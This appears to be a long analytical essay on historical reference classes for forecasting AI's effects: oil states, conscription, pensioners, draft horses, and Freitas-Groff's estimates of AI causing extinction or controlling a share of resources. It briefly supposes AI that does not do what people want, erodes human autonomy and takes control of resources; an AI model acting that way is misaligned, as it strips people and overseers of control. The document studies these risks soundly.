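Norway adopted its constitution in 1814 and had universal suffrage by 1913. When drillers found the large Ekofisk oil field in 1969, the country already had parties, courts, unions and a free press to argue over the money. The government puts its oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad, and plans to spend only about 3 percent of the fund a year. Prospectors struck oil in Saudi Arabia in 1938, six years after the kingdom was founded. The king had no elected parliament to answer to, and oil helped his successors avoid creating one.

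Institutions are probably only part of the explanation, because Norway was also richer and relied less on oil. In 1995, fuel exports were worth 13 percent of its GDP, compared with 34 percent in Saudi Arabia. Ross estimates that oil does more harm in poor countries. In his model, a country of 20 million people that begins exporting $10 billion of oil a year loses 0.93 points on the ten-point scale if its income per person is $800, but 0.16 points if it is $8,000. Earlier elections also don't guarantee that democracy will last, since Venezuela was a democracy from 1958 and still slid into authoritarian rule after 1999.

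Today's rich democracies would face AI in a position closer to Norway's, and dictatorships in one closer to Saudi Arabia's. That is encouraging for people in the democracies, but Norway has never been able to do without its people's work. About three-quarters of working-age Norwegians have jobs, and their taxes still fund much of the government's spending.

The Gulf states also show that being needed does not by itself give people power. To have bargaining power, they must also be able to withhold what others need. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up almost nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, but they cannot vote and can lose the right to stay if they lose their jobs. Citizens, whose labour matters much less, have public jobs and free health care. Enslaved people in the American South were likewise indispensable to the planters but had no rights.

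In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one participant argued that even very bad governments have mostly not killed or starved a large part of their citizens, and that this holds only while people remain economically indispensable. Cambodia is an exception, since between 1975 and 1979 its government killed or starved roughly a fifth of the population while relying on the same people to grow its rice.

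### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the resource curse to AI. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect governments and companies to lose their reason to invest in ordinary people once AI does the work. Drago and Laine want to strengthen democratic institutions before this happens, and to spread AI widely so that people can use it to remain economically useful.

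AI could weaken people's position more than oil has. Oil money spares a government from taxing its workers, but the country still needs people to teach, build and fight. AI might do that work as well. But oil is easy for a government to seize because it stays in one place, and if Andersen and Ross are right, it became politically harmful only when the profits went to governments. The effect of AI would therefore depend largely on who receives the income from it. A government must still consider what shareholders want if it taxes millions of them, but not if it owns the industry.

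In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson accepts that states may lose their reason to serve citizens, but argues that power would pass to a small number of capital owners, executives and officials, who would have no reason to let AI displace them as well. He guesses that all humans losing power, even though AI reliably does what its owners want, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by AI that does not do what people want.

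Oil states support Davidson on this point, since their wealth strengthened ruling families and officials. But oil cannot advise a minister or run a ministry, as AI might. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied to him that leaders often serve their institutions more than they control them, citing Britain's tax authority, which still collects money in the king's name although the king no longer decides how to spend it. The disagreement makes little difference to most people, who would lose their influence either way. It matters a great deal to forecasters, because history has many examples of power passing to a few people and none of humans losing it altogether.

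### Mass armies and what soldiers received

States have also needed people to fight. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage examined taxes in 20 countries over two centuries and concluded that mass conscription was the main reason governments began to tax the rich heavily. If poor men had to risk their lives while the rich stayed home and profited from the war, it seemed fair to make the rich pay more tax. Britain's top income tax rate rose from about 8 percent before the First World War to just over 50 percent by its end. The American rate rose from 7 percent in 1913 to 77 percent in 1918. Rates rose much less in countries that did not raise mass armies, and Scheve and Stasavage found that extending the vote had little effect by itself.

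Many soldiers gained political rights too. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men aged 21 or over, and to men aged 19 and 20 who had served in the war. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men of that age for Vietnam.

Armies grew and shrank largely for technical reasons. In a study with Massimiliano Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage argue that railways made mass armies possible by carrying and supplying millions of men, and that accurate long-range weapons later made such armies less useful. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973. The aftermath is a small test of whether governments take back concessions once they no longer need the people who won them.

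After conscription ended, the United States and Britain reversed much of their heavy taxation of high incomes. The top American rate was 70 percent when the draft ended and 28 percent by 1988, and it is now 37 percent. Britain's top rate on earnings fell from 83 percent in the late 1970s to 40 percent in 1988. But the end of conscription was probably not the only cause. The United States had already cut its top rate from 91 to 70 percent in the 1960s, during the draft, and Britain kept very high rates for almost 20 years after its last call-up. Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars, also came to tax high incomes heavily, and it cut its top rates sharply in 1991 while it was still conscripting young men.

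Neither Britain nor the United States took back the vote. Voting rights also depended less on military service than the examples from 1918 and 1971 suggest. Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 without serving in any army, while Switzerland conscripted its men and denied women a vote in national elections until 1971. North Korea conscripts most of its young people but gives them no real say in government.

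Former conscripts and their children have kept the vote for more than half a century after the state stopped needing them as soldiers. This is fairly good evidence that established rights can outlast the reason for granting them. It is weaker evidence about AI, because their governments still needed them as workers and taxpayers.

### Pensioners

Retired people are harder to explain if political power depends on being useful to the state, because they keep their votes and receive a large share of public spending. Since 2011, Britain has normally raised its state pension by the highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5 percent, but it makes no such promise about the wages of the people who pay for the pension.

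A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author argued in the same discussion that old people's influence mostly fades well before they die, as they lose their jobs and contact with the people who shape culture and politics, and that almost everyone else can expect the same. That may be true of culture, but it describes elections poorly. About three-quarters of American citizens aged 65 to 74 voted in 2020, compared with about half of those aged 18 to 24.

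A better reply is that workers pay for pensions and expect to receive one themselves. The fact that workers pay is a serious problem for the comparison. If there is one pensioner for every three workers, and each pension is half the average wage, workers must give up a sixth of their pay. If nine in ten adults had no work, each worker would have to pay for nine such pensions, which would total four and a half times the average wage. The money would have to come from the owners of AI, and the richest of them would never expect to need such a pension.

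People sometimes pay to support groups they do not expect to join. Adults who have been severely disabled since birth receive public support in every rich democracy, and in many they can vote. But they are a small group, and most have relatives who work and vote. Supporting a whole population without work would cost much more, although growth could make it affordable. If total income grew tenfold and the population stayed the same, the government could give everyone today's average income with 10 percent of the new total.

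Pensioners have also shown that people who have no work to withhold can win concessions. In January 2005, the Russian government replaced their free transport and some other benefits with small cash payments. Pensioners blocked roads in many cities, and within weeks the government brought forward a pension rise and many regions restored free or cheap travel. Elections were already a weak check on the government by then, so the protests probably mattered more than the pensioners' votes. Unlike automated police, the officers who faced them had parents and grandparents losing the same benefits.

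However, being able to vote does not guarantee a particular income. Greece repeatedly cut pensions after 2010 as a condition of its emergency loans, although pensioners had as many votes as before.

Davidson suggested a way to make people less dependent on yearly government decisions. The state would use taxes on AI to give everyone a sum of money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. Everyone would then have an income from property. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* objected that property rights and taxation both depend on the state to enforce them, so people would rely on it even more than they do now. Davidson answered that people already depend on it completely.

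According to a further reply in the discussion, losing work would still make a difference. A worker who loses all her savings can earn more, which limits the harm a single theft or bad government can do, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. People who own such a fund, with no other way to earn a living, would be in the pensioner's position for their whole lives.

Davidson also argues that a gradual change would give people time to see the problem and respond, and that they could use AI to help. This is a reasonable hope if people act early. Workers could strike for a share in AI while employers still needed them, but the same strike would put little pressure on employers once AI could do the work.

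## Probabilities derived from historical cases

Most people who cite horses or aristocrats in arguments about AI never calculate a probability from them. Freitas-Groff tried to calculate one from history, and as far as he knew in 2023, nobody had done so before for superhuman AGI. He collected dozens of historical frequencies, sorted them into six reference classes and averaged the results. His list doesn't include horses, vanished occupations or displaced ruling classes, so his numbers are only an indirect guide to what happens to people who lose to a cheaper competitor.

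He estimated how likely superhuman AI is to cause human extinction and what share of the resources otherwise available to people would come under its control. The table shows his averages for the first fifty years of superhuman AI.

| Reference class | Extinction | Share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| New, more capable species | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Known threats to human survival, such as asteroids | 0.005% | – |
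| Governments and companies | – | 20% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Product defects | 2.3% | – |
| Weighted average | 3.75% | 15.7% |

He chose the weights by judgment. He started with equal weights, reduced them where two measures were nearly the same, and gave the most weight to new species and the next most to known threats. He thought the other classes were much less informative. Depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes, the chance of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and the share of resources ranged from 5 to 60 percent.

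### What happens when a new species arrives

Arguments about AI often compare it to a new species, usually by remarking that the fate of gorillas now depends on people. Freitas-Groff tried to estimate a probability from this comparison. About half of all megafauna species died out soon after humans arrived, which would suggest a 50 percent chance of extinction for a species that meets a more intelligent newcomer.

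But other intelligent species have also appeared. There are eight living species of great ape, including humans, and he knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven. If the class consists of great apes, the average newcomer eliminated one-eighth of 50 percent, or 6.25 percent. If it consists of all 450 or so species of primate, the figure is 0.11 percent. The same extinctions therefore yield three rates, the highest 450 times the lowest, and better fossil evidence would not show which to use.

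The share of resources depends just as much on what counts as a resource. People use about half the world's land. They and their domesticated animals make up 4 percent of animal biomass, the total weight of living animals, but only 0.016 percent of all biomass, most of which is plants.

He also had to decide how quickly AI would act. Humans took thousands of years to kill off the megafauna, so measured in calendar time, a new species does almost nothing in its first fifty years. AI might work much faster, so he estimated how many computations human brains had performed before the megafauna disappeared, and how soon AI would match that number. He gave AI about a 25 percent chance of doing so within ten years and treated it as certain within fifty. For the fifty-year share of resources, he weighted calendar time and computation equally, which halved the result.

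Some of his evidence concerns competition more directly. Islands where people introduced mammals have lost many of their birds. Each additional predator species raised a bird species' risk of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while additional plant-eaters had no measurable effect. Predators eat birds, whereas plant-eaters mostly affect them by using or damaging their habitat, so this is slight evidence that competing for resources is less deadly than being hunted. He also considered competitive exclusion, the ecological theory that two species living in the same way in the same place cannot coexist for long. The theory resembles the argument that AI will leave no room for people, but he found little empirical support for the theory.

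### Earlier inventions, governments and companies

No invention has ever wiped out humanity, so a simple count gives a base rate of zero. To avoid treating extinction as impossible, Freitas-Groff used a standard prior for someone who knows nothing about a frequency. It works as if he had already seen half an extinction and half a survival. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the chance that the next one causes extinction is

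½ / (n + 1)

His results imply that he counted 9 broad categories of threatening invention, which gives ½ / 10, or 5 percent. When he counted inventions separately, there were about 81, which gives ½ / 82, or 0.6 percent. Splitting the same history into smaller pieces therefore lowers the estimated probability of extinction about eightfold. With no inventions, the formula gives 50 percent, so the 5 percent depends heavily on the prior. He suggests treating these figures as upper bounds, since they exclude other evidence, such as the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have already survived.

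For the other outcome, he asked how often an invention transformed the world as much as writing or the Industrial Revolution did. He estimated 18 percent for inventions that might have looked potentially transformative in advance, and 1.3 percent for all the historic inventions on his list. He used these probabilities in place of a share of resources, though he admitted that the two are quite different.

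The exercise includes governments and companies because they combine many people's minds and can therefore do things no individual can. Government spending equals about 44 percent of US output, and companies hold more than half of the world's assets. They are a difficult case because they consist of people, who also benefit from much of what these organisations own.

He considered two measures that come closer to displacement, but rejected them because they mostly reflect absorption into a larger group, not anything like extinction. One was self-employment. By his account, nearly everyone was self-employed before the Industrial Revolution, compared with about 10 percent of American workers now. The other was linguists' projection that 90 percent of minority languages will disappear. His reason is a good one for an estimate of extinction, but people can also lose influence by being absorbed.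 A weaver who gave up his own loom for a mill job survived and may have earned more, but someone else now decided when and how he worked.

### Averages that are higher than they should be

Freitas-Groff calculated geometric means as well as ordinary averages. A geometric mean multiplies the estimates together and takes a root, so one high estimate has less effect on the result. For extinction, the ordinary average is 3.75 percent and the geometric mean is 0.03 percent. Several of his geometric means are higher than the corresponding ordinary averages, which is impossible if both use the same numbers and weights.

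For governments and companies, the geometric mean is 29 percent and the ordinary average is 20 percent. The geometric mean can be higher because he averaged odds instead of probabilities. For example, probabilities of 50 and 99.9 percent correspond to odds of 1 to 1 and 999 to 1. The geometric mean of 1 and 999 is about 32, and odds of 32 to 1 correspond to 97 percent, whereas the ordinary average of the two probabilities is 75 percent. Averaging odds is a respectable method, but any probability close to 0 or 100 percent greatly influences the result.

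One of his seven measures of organisations' power is the share of people who are citizens of some country, which is 99.9 percent. If all seven long-run measures have equal weight, their odds average 60 percent. Without citizenship, the average is 34 percent. Being a citizen doesn't mean that the state controls everything a person owns, so this measure probably shouldn't affect the average so much.

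To estimate deaths from AI, he fitted several statistical distributions to the few recorded deaths and extrapolated to 8 billion, although none of the distributions passed a test of fit. Nine of the twelve results were zero, which would make their geometric mean zero, so he replaced the zeros with the smallest positive result for that calculation but not for the ordinary average. Replacing them in both would raise the ordinary average from 0.07 to 0.16 percent, slightly above the geometric mean of 0.14 percent.

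The estimate of AI's share of the economy appears to contain an error. It gives 30.5 percent as the average of the individual forecasts for the first fifty years, but those forecasts range from 52 to 69 percent, so their average cannot be that low. The figure is about half the correct average, which suggests that it was halved to allow for slower progress and that the geometric mean of 56 percent was left unchanged by mistake.

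The most important discrepancy affects his main result, that AI would control an average of 16 to 26 percent of resources. The 26 percent figure is the geometric mean for the first fifty years, but the corresponding figures are 0.8 percent for the first ten years and 3.3 percent for all time. AI is unlikely to control a share eight times as large after fifty years as over all time.

Averaging the odds for his four classes with equal weights gives about 5 percent. New species have by far the lowest figure, so the extra weight he says he gave them would lower the result further. Leaving out new species gives 27 percent, close to the published number, so the spreadsheet may have omitted them by accident. If so, the range for control should be roughly 3 to 16 percent.

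### Why control comes out higher than extinction

Even with that correction, both methods of averaging give a share of resources several times higher than the chance of extinction. This is partly because a stronger party can take a great deal without destroying the weaker one. People use half of the land, but most other species still exist. Governments spend a large part of national income, and their citizens usually survive.

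The choice of classes also widens the gap. Freitas-Groff included asteroids and other known threats only in the extinction average, which they lower, and governments and companies only in the control average, which they raise. Among new species, the class he trusted most, the two outcomes are almost equally likely, at 6.7 percent for extinction and 6.0 percent for control.

The two numbers also measure different things. The extinction figure is a probability, while the control figure is an average share of resources. An average of 16 percent could mean that AI is certain to control 16 percent of resources, which would leave people with most resources, or that it has a 16 percent chance of controlling everything, which might leave people with nothing.

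AI's control of resources also doesn't necessarily come at people's expense. He explained to a reader that people would keep their autonomy if they decided what AI did with the resources. He guessed that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10 percent of the future. That guess is more relevant than either of his averages to whether people will lose their influence, but he chose it as a sort of midpoint between the two outcomes, so no historical frequency directly supports it.

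### Estimating mass unemployment

Job losses are much better documented than the arrival of new species. Vasco Grilo, who regards AI mostly as a normal technology, has used records of job losses to argue that mass unemployment is very unlikely. He also describes his bet on a related forecast in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* (2025).

The two men agreed to the bet in May 2025. If US unemployment averages more than 8 percent in 2027, Grilo will donate $2,000 to a cause of Manheim's choice. Otherwise, Manheim will donate $1,000 to a cause of Grilo's choice. Manheim breaks even on average if the chance of such high unemployment is one in three, since he would win twice as much as he would lose.

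The historical record favours Grilo. Annual unemployment was above 8 percent in 8 of the 76 years from 1948 to 2023, or about 11 percent. Those years belong to only four episodes (1975, 1982–83, 2009–12 and 2020), so the rate is less certain than 76 years of data might suggest.

Manheim made the bet partly because he expected rapid AI progress and partly because he was pessimistic about American economic policy and thought a recession increasingly likely. He thought people would probably lose jobs to AI if AI companies kept doing well, and that the stock market might crash if they did badly. He described the odds as close to fair and said he mainly wanted his views on the record. A win for either man will therefore be weak evidence about AI. One reader, Thomas Kwa, thought Manheim should have received odds of 3 to 1 or better. Kwa doubted that AI could eliminate so many jobs by 2027 that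 people could not find others, especially while it was making the economy grow.

For more extreme unemployment there are no cases since 1948 to count, so Grilo extrapolated from the highest rates on record. He fitted Pareto distributions, in which the chance of exceeding a level falls as a power of that level. Scientists use the same kind of curve for wars and epidemics, in which a few events are far larger than the rest. Starting from the eight years above 8 percent, the formula is

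chance of at least u percent in a given year = (8/76) × (8.1/u)^a

The exponent a determines how quickly extreme years become rarer. A straight line through the eight highest years, plotted on logarithmic scales, gives an exponent of about 8. The table uses this simplified version of the method, so its results only roughly indicate the size of his estimates.

| Unemployment of at least | Chance in any one year |
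|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 50 |
| 25% | 1 in 80,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 20 million |

These figures are less precise than they look because they depend on how the curve is fitted. Another common method gives an exponent of nearly 10, which makes 25 percent unemployment almost ten times less likely. Grilo fitted the curve to various numbers of years and found that the years with the highest unemployment suggested a steeper fall than the rest. He trusted those years most for predicting extremes, which favoured the lower probabilities.

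A bigger problem is that US unemployment reached about 25 percent in 1933, 15 years before the data begin. By this calculation, that should happen once in 80,000 years. A curve fitted to the decades after 1948 describes an economy with unemployment insurance, deposit insurance and a government that usually fights recessions. It cannot show what would happen if those conditions changed, and advanced AI could change them. Grilo expected AI to make extreme unemployment more likely than the curve implies, but he still thought that many people who worry about global catastrophes give the historical record too little weight.

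### High joblessness with low unemployment

Even a perfect forecast of the official unemployment rate could miss the loss of nearly all work. The rate is the number of jobseekers divided by the number of people who are either working or looking for work, so it leaves out people without jobs who have not looked for one in the previous four weeks.

Suppose that out of 100 adults, 60 have jobs and 2.5 are looking for one. The unemployment rate is 2.5 out of 62.5, or 4 percent. If AI then takes over nearly everything, so that 5 adults still have jobs, 0.2 are looking and the others have given up, the rate is 0.2 out of 5.2, or 3.8 percent. The unemployment rate has fallen slightly even though employment has fallen by more than 90 percent.

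Grilo expects something like this. He predicts that within decades or centuries AI will do almost all work, with hardly any human unemployment. If this goes well, people will be happy to let AI do everything, and anyone who still wants a job can have one that is slightly fake, since AI could do it more efficiently. But he accepts that unemployment could also be negligible if almost everyone were homeless and had stopped looking for work. His low estimates for mass unemployment are therefore compatible with people losing almost all their economic importance. The share of adults with jobs, or labour's share of income, would measure that loss better.

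### Probabilities that come from argument

Many well-known estimates of the risk from AI are not based on counts of past cases. Duvenaud, for example, has put the chance of a disastrous outcome by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent. That estimate is based on the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*, and his comparison with the English aristocracy only illustrates the argument.

The collapse in demand for horses' labor is also usually cited to show that an entire workforce can go from indispensable to unwanted. A forecaster who thought this impossible would have to reconsider, but a single case can't provide a base rate. Leontief and Jones didn't need one to use horses as a warning.

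Estimates based on argument vary widely. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and successful forecasters spent months trying to change each other's minds about threats to humanity. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reports the tournament's results for human extinction from AI by 2100.

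| Group | Lower quarter | Median | Upper quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Forecasting experts | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others. The institute then brought together a smaller group for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Participants worried about AI gave a median probability of 20 percent for an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.12 percent. *Roots of Disagreement* attributed much of the difference to broader views about the world. The worried group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, and the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for prediction.

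This suggests that the two camps disagreed less about the right base rate than about how far arguments should move an estimate away from it. Going from 0.12 percent to 20 percent multiplies the odds by about 200. To justify that, the arguments and evidence would have to be about 200 times more likely to appear in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that is not. Sceptics think clever arguments for disasters that never happen are far too common for the ratio to be that high.

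### The objection that no reference class exists

Narayanan and Kapoor think that a base rate for extinction from AI is meaningless, because such an extinction would be "an event like no other". An insurer can predict car accidents from the records of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of similar drivers might change the estimate by 20 percent. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has argued that even unusual political events belong to some class. A Greek exit from the euro, for example, could have been classed with the many failed negotiations or with the smaller number of withdrawals from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for politics, but think extinction from AI is much less like anything on record than those political events are.

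They reject animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. They argue that the main uncertainties are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether anyone will lose control of it, and that none of these cases helps answer either question. They contrast AI with asteroids, for which scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often large ones occur.

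They admit that the difference is "a matter of degree, not kind", since no event has a single correct class. The objection is therefore strong against a probability of extinction, nearly as strong against one for the permanent loss of human influence, and much weaker against a forecast of how many clerks will lose their jobs in the next five years, because many similar workers have faced new machines. Their conclusion is limited to public policy. They do not object to academic forecasts or to learning general lessons from history, but they think governments need better reasons before restricting people's freedom.

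They argue that a forecaster's track record cannot replace a reference class, because it is almost no evidence of skill with very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1 percent. If the two forecasters predict different events, it would take about a hundred million predictions under one common scoring rule to be 95 percent sure that the better one scores higher. If both predict the same events, a rough calculation suggests that 100,000 would be enough, but nobody makes that many predictions either. A forecaster who says 1 percent when the true probability is one in a million could therefore keep an excellent reputation.

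### Reference class tennis

Other critics object that there are too many reference classes to choose from. Scott Alexander gives the best-known example in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to Tyler Cowen on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a radically new technology, and that people should go ahead with AI as they had with fire and the printing press. One possible defence of this view is that none of the hundred or so major inventions since farming began has killed everyone, so the base rate is about 0 percent.

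Alexander answers with a different class. He writes that an intelligent species has given rise to a more intelligent one about a dozen times, as when *Homo habilis* gave rise to *Homo erectus*, and that the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, which gives a base rate of about 100 percent. Members of the forum LessWrong call this exchange "reference class tennis" and say the only way to win is not to play. Alexander thinks that choosing between base rates takes as much argument as approaching the question any other way. His own estimate of human extinction from AI was 33 percent, which he did not derive from either class.

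If one reference class gives a probability of 0 percent and the other gives 100 percent, their weighted average equals the weight on the second class. A forecaster who gives that class one-third of the weight gets 33 percent, and one who gives it one-tenth gets 10 percent. The forecasters then disagree only about the weights, which they can't get from any historical record.

The example is less evenly balanced if both players have to defend their facts. Alexander's 100 percent assumes that every earlier human species died out because of its successor. Freitas-Groff considered extinct human species as a class while preparing his estimates, and concluded that *Homo sapiens* might have caused the extinction of about one of roughly 18 other human species, or 6 percent, with Neanderthals the best candidate. Some of the others disappeared partly by interbreeding, and the study he found most convincing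 attributed most of the extinctions to climate change. He thought the evidence too uncertain for a separate class, but he gave his class of new species more weight because its average was similar to 6 percent. His count covers only the effects of *Homo sapiens*, while Alexander's includes earlier successions. Even so, anyone using a rate near 100 percent would need to show that the successors caused the extinctions.

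Freitas-Groff responds to the general objection by arguing that some reference classes are more plausible than others, even when many are possible, and that the spread of results can still indicate a reasonable range. He also agrees with Yudkowsky that people should not use the outside view to end an argument. He recommends starting from a base rate, then adjusting the odds according to the strength of the particular arguments about AI.

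His defence works better for checking other people's estimates than for producing one. Suppose someone claims that history supports a 10 percent chance of AI causing extinction. No reweighting of his five class averages for extinction can produce that figure, because the highest is 6.7 percent. That person needs a narrower comparison, such as megafauna, half of which died out after humans arrived, and a reason to exclude the seven other great apes. Without these, the 10 percent comes from an argument about AI, and critics should examine that argument instead of the history.

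## Which cases resemble AI, and how the choice changes the estimate

A forecaster who bases an estimate on draft horses or landed families has to explain why AI resembles that case more than the others. The forecasting post *Multitudinous outside views* points out that this judgment has to come first, because nobody can find the rate of similar events without some idea of what makes them similar. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting* (2023), Kahneman advised picking more than one reference class. He said the estimate is probably about right if their statistics agree, but the forecaster needs to think more if they differ.

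Outcomes differed greatly across these cases. Horses lost nearly all their work, while young women in cities that automated their telephone exchanges were about as likely to have a job as before. The table compares the cases on features that affected these outcomes.

| Feature | Draft horses | Workers in lost occupations | Established firms | Landed elites | Citizens of oil states | Humans facing AI |
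|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement is general | Yes, by the 1940s | No | No, one market at a time | No | No, oil replaces taxes but not work | Disputed |
| Can learn other work | Barely | Yes | Often | Yes | Yes | Yes, but AI may learn it too |
| Own the replacement | No | Rarely | Can often buy it | Some did | Only through the state | Some people do |
| Can vote | No | Mostly, since the 1920s | No, but they can lobby | Yes, and many held office | Seldom in free elections | In democracies |
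| Their spending sustains demand | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, while they have an income |
| Replacement acts on its own | No | No | Yes, through people | Yes, through people | No | Partly |
| Time it took | 15 years in cities, 40 on farms | One night to several decades | Often a few years | 10 years (samurai) to a century | About a decade | Unknown |

### The disputed entries

The first entry for horses depends on the date. In 1915 it would have been "no", because tractors could do only part of a horse's work. The first entry for AI could change in the same way.

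That entry also affects several of the others, so a forecaster can't simply count how many features two cases share. Counting could overstate how much humans facing AI differ from horses. People can retrain, vote, own property and spend money, but retraining is worth little if AI can learn the new job just as quickly, and most people's spending comes from their wages. If AI became a general substitute, people would have to rely mainly on their votes and property.

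Ownership is hard to classify for AI because "humans" could mean humanity as a whole or a typical worker. People own all the AI companies, so humanity resembles the landowners who could have invested in factories, while someone who owns no shares in them is closer to the handloom weaver.

The spending entry for oil states is uncertain because much of what their citizens spend comes from public jobs and subsidies. That money supports shops and restaurants only while the state keeps paying it.

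"Acts on its own" can mean finishing tasks without help, or keeping and investing what one earns. AI can already do the first for some tasks, but the law does not let it do the second. The industrialists who overtook the landowners could do both, and Beren's argument about lost ownership depends mostly on the second.

The most relevant precedent depends on the kind of loss. Whether people keep their jobs depends mainly on how general the replacement is and whether they can learn other work, so horses are the most relevant precedent for the loss of paid work. People's income also depends on what they own, which makes landed families the most relevant precedent for the loss of relative wealth. Their influence depends heavily on whether their votes still count, so oil states are the most relevant precedent for the loss of influence.

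### An illustration with two classes

The following calculation is only an illustration. One class contains ten technologies that left human employment standing, such as the power loom, the railway and the computer. The other contains the single general substitute that ended horses' employment. The prior is the one Freitas-Groff used for past inventions, which statisticians call Beta(0.5, 0.5). After k collapses in n cases, the estimated chance of a collapse in the next case is

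(k + 0.5)/(n + 1)

The ten technologies give 0.5/11, or 4.5 percent. The horses give 1.5/2, or 75 percent. A forecaster who thinks AI belongs mostly with the earlier technologies might weight the two classes 80 to 20:

0.8 × 4.5% + 0.2 × 75% ≈ 19%

Other weights give very different answers.

| Weight on the ten technologies | Weight on horses | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 8% |
| 90% | 10% | 12% |
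| 80% | 20% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 20% | 80% | 61% |

Adding more historical cases would barely change the estimate. Ten more technologies that left employment intact would lower the 19 percent estimate to 17 percent, whereas moving another ten percentage points of weight to the horse case would raise it to 26 percent.

The 75 percent for horses also comes mostly from the prior, because one case is very weak evidence. A forecaster who first treated every rate as equally likely would get 67 percent from the same case. One who first expected a collapse about one time in ten, with as much confidence as ten earlier cases would justify, would get 18 percent. Even with the original prior, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 percent to nearly 100 percent.

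The ten technologies are also weaker evidence than the 4.5 percent estimate implies. Freitas-Groff checks his figures by calculating how high the true rate could be before the record became very surprising. If each new technology had a 37 percent chance of ending human employment, there would still be a 1 percent chance that none of the ten would cause a collapse. A rate above 37 percent is therefore hard to believe, but a rate of 10 or 15 percent is quite compatible with the record.

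### Selection and overlap

People cite horses because demand for their work collapsed. Hardly anyone cites sheepdogs in arguments about unemployment, though they still herd sheep on farms that have quad bikes. Customs officers still use dogs to find drugs, blind people use guide dogs, and almond growers rent honeybees to pollinate their trees. Other animals did lose their work. Oxen no longer pull ploughs in rich countries, radio replaced messenger pigeons, and the small dogs that ran in wheels to turn roasting spits had disappeared by about 1900.

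Adding draft horses makes four collapses and four survivals, so the formula gives 50 percent instead of 75. In the 80 to 20 illustration, the estimate falls from 19 to 14 percent. This list isn't a proper sample either, since someone else would think of different animals. But no machine yet does any of the survivors' jobs as well at a reasonable price. The survivors are therefore evidence about what happens when the replacement is limited, which does little to reassure anyone who expects AI to be general.

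Many trades end up somewhere between survival and collapse. Swiss watchmaking employed about 90,000 people in 1970 and little more than 30,000 by the mid-1980s, after cheap quartz watches arrived. It later recovered some of those jobs, partly by selling mechanical watches as luxuries. A forecaster who records this as either a collapse or a survival loses most of this information.

Selection might also affect the reassuring cases. Freitas-Groff notes a version of this problem for extinction, since nobody would be left to record it. The problem is milder for employment, because people who had lost their work to machines could still write about it. The lack of any recorded society where this happened is therefore real but limited evidence.

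Several of the cases also overlap. Tractors displaced both farm horses and farm workers. Railways created station work for horses and later helped bring in the cheap American grain that reduced English farm rents. Typesetters and typists both lost work to the computer, so treating desktop publishing and word processing as two technologies would count much of the same evidence twice.

Freitas-Groff gave overlapping measures less weight, and a common statistical approximation does something similar. If the outcomes of n cases have an average correlation of r, they are worth about as much as

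n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent cases. With a correlation of 0.3, the ten technologies are worth only 2.7 cases. The estimate from that class then rises from 4.5 to 14 percent, and the weighted estimate rises from 19 to 26 percent. Nobody has measured the correlation, so 0.3 is another judgment.

### Two questions instead of one

The weight on horses in the illustration is really a guess about technology. Someone who gives horses 20 percent of the weight is roughly saying that AI has a 20 percent chance of becoming for people what the engine was for horses. It is clearer to estimate that chance openly and then ask what would follow:

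chance of a loss = chance that AI becomes a general substitute × chance of that loss if it does

A forecaster has to estimate the second factor separately for each kind of loss. The table shows how this works, using invented figures for two forecasters who agree completely about the consequences of general AI but disagree about how likely it is.

| Loss | Chance if AI is a general substitute | Overall, if general AI is 10% likely | Overall, if general AI is 40% likely |
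|---|---|---|---|
| Most people's paid work | 80% | 8% | 32% |
| Most people's political influence, permanently | 30% | 3% | 12% |
| Human existence | 5% | 0.5% | 2% |

These forecasters disagree only about the machines, so they have no reason to argue about horses or aristocrats. Two others might agree about the machines but disagree about whether voting rights would outlast the need for workers, and the history of oil states and conscription is relevant to that disagreement. The formula leaves out losses that more limited AI could cause, but a forecaster can use the record of lost occupations directly for those.

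History is most useful for the second factor. Horses show how a general substitute can push the value of work below the cost of the worker's upkeep, and the other cases offer partial evidence on whether property and votes would protect people who were no longer needed. History is much less informative about the first factor. The tractor shows that engineers can remove a machine's limitations one after another, but not whether they will do so for AI, which is better judged from evidence about the AI systems themselves.

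### How general AI was in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. Agents are AI systems that carry out many steps without a person directing each one. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

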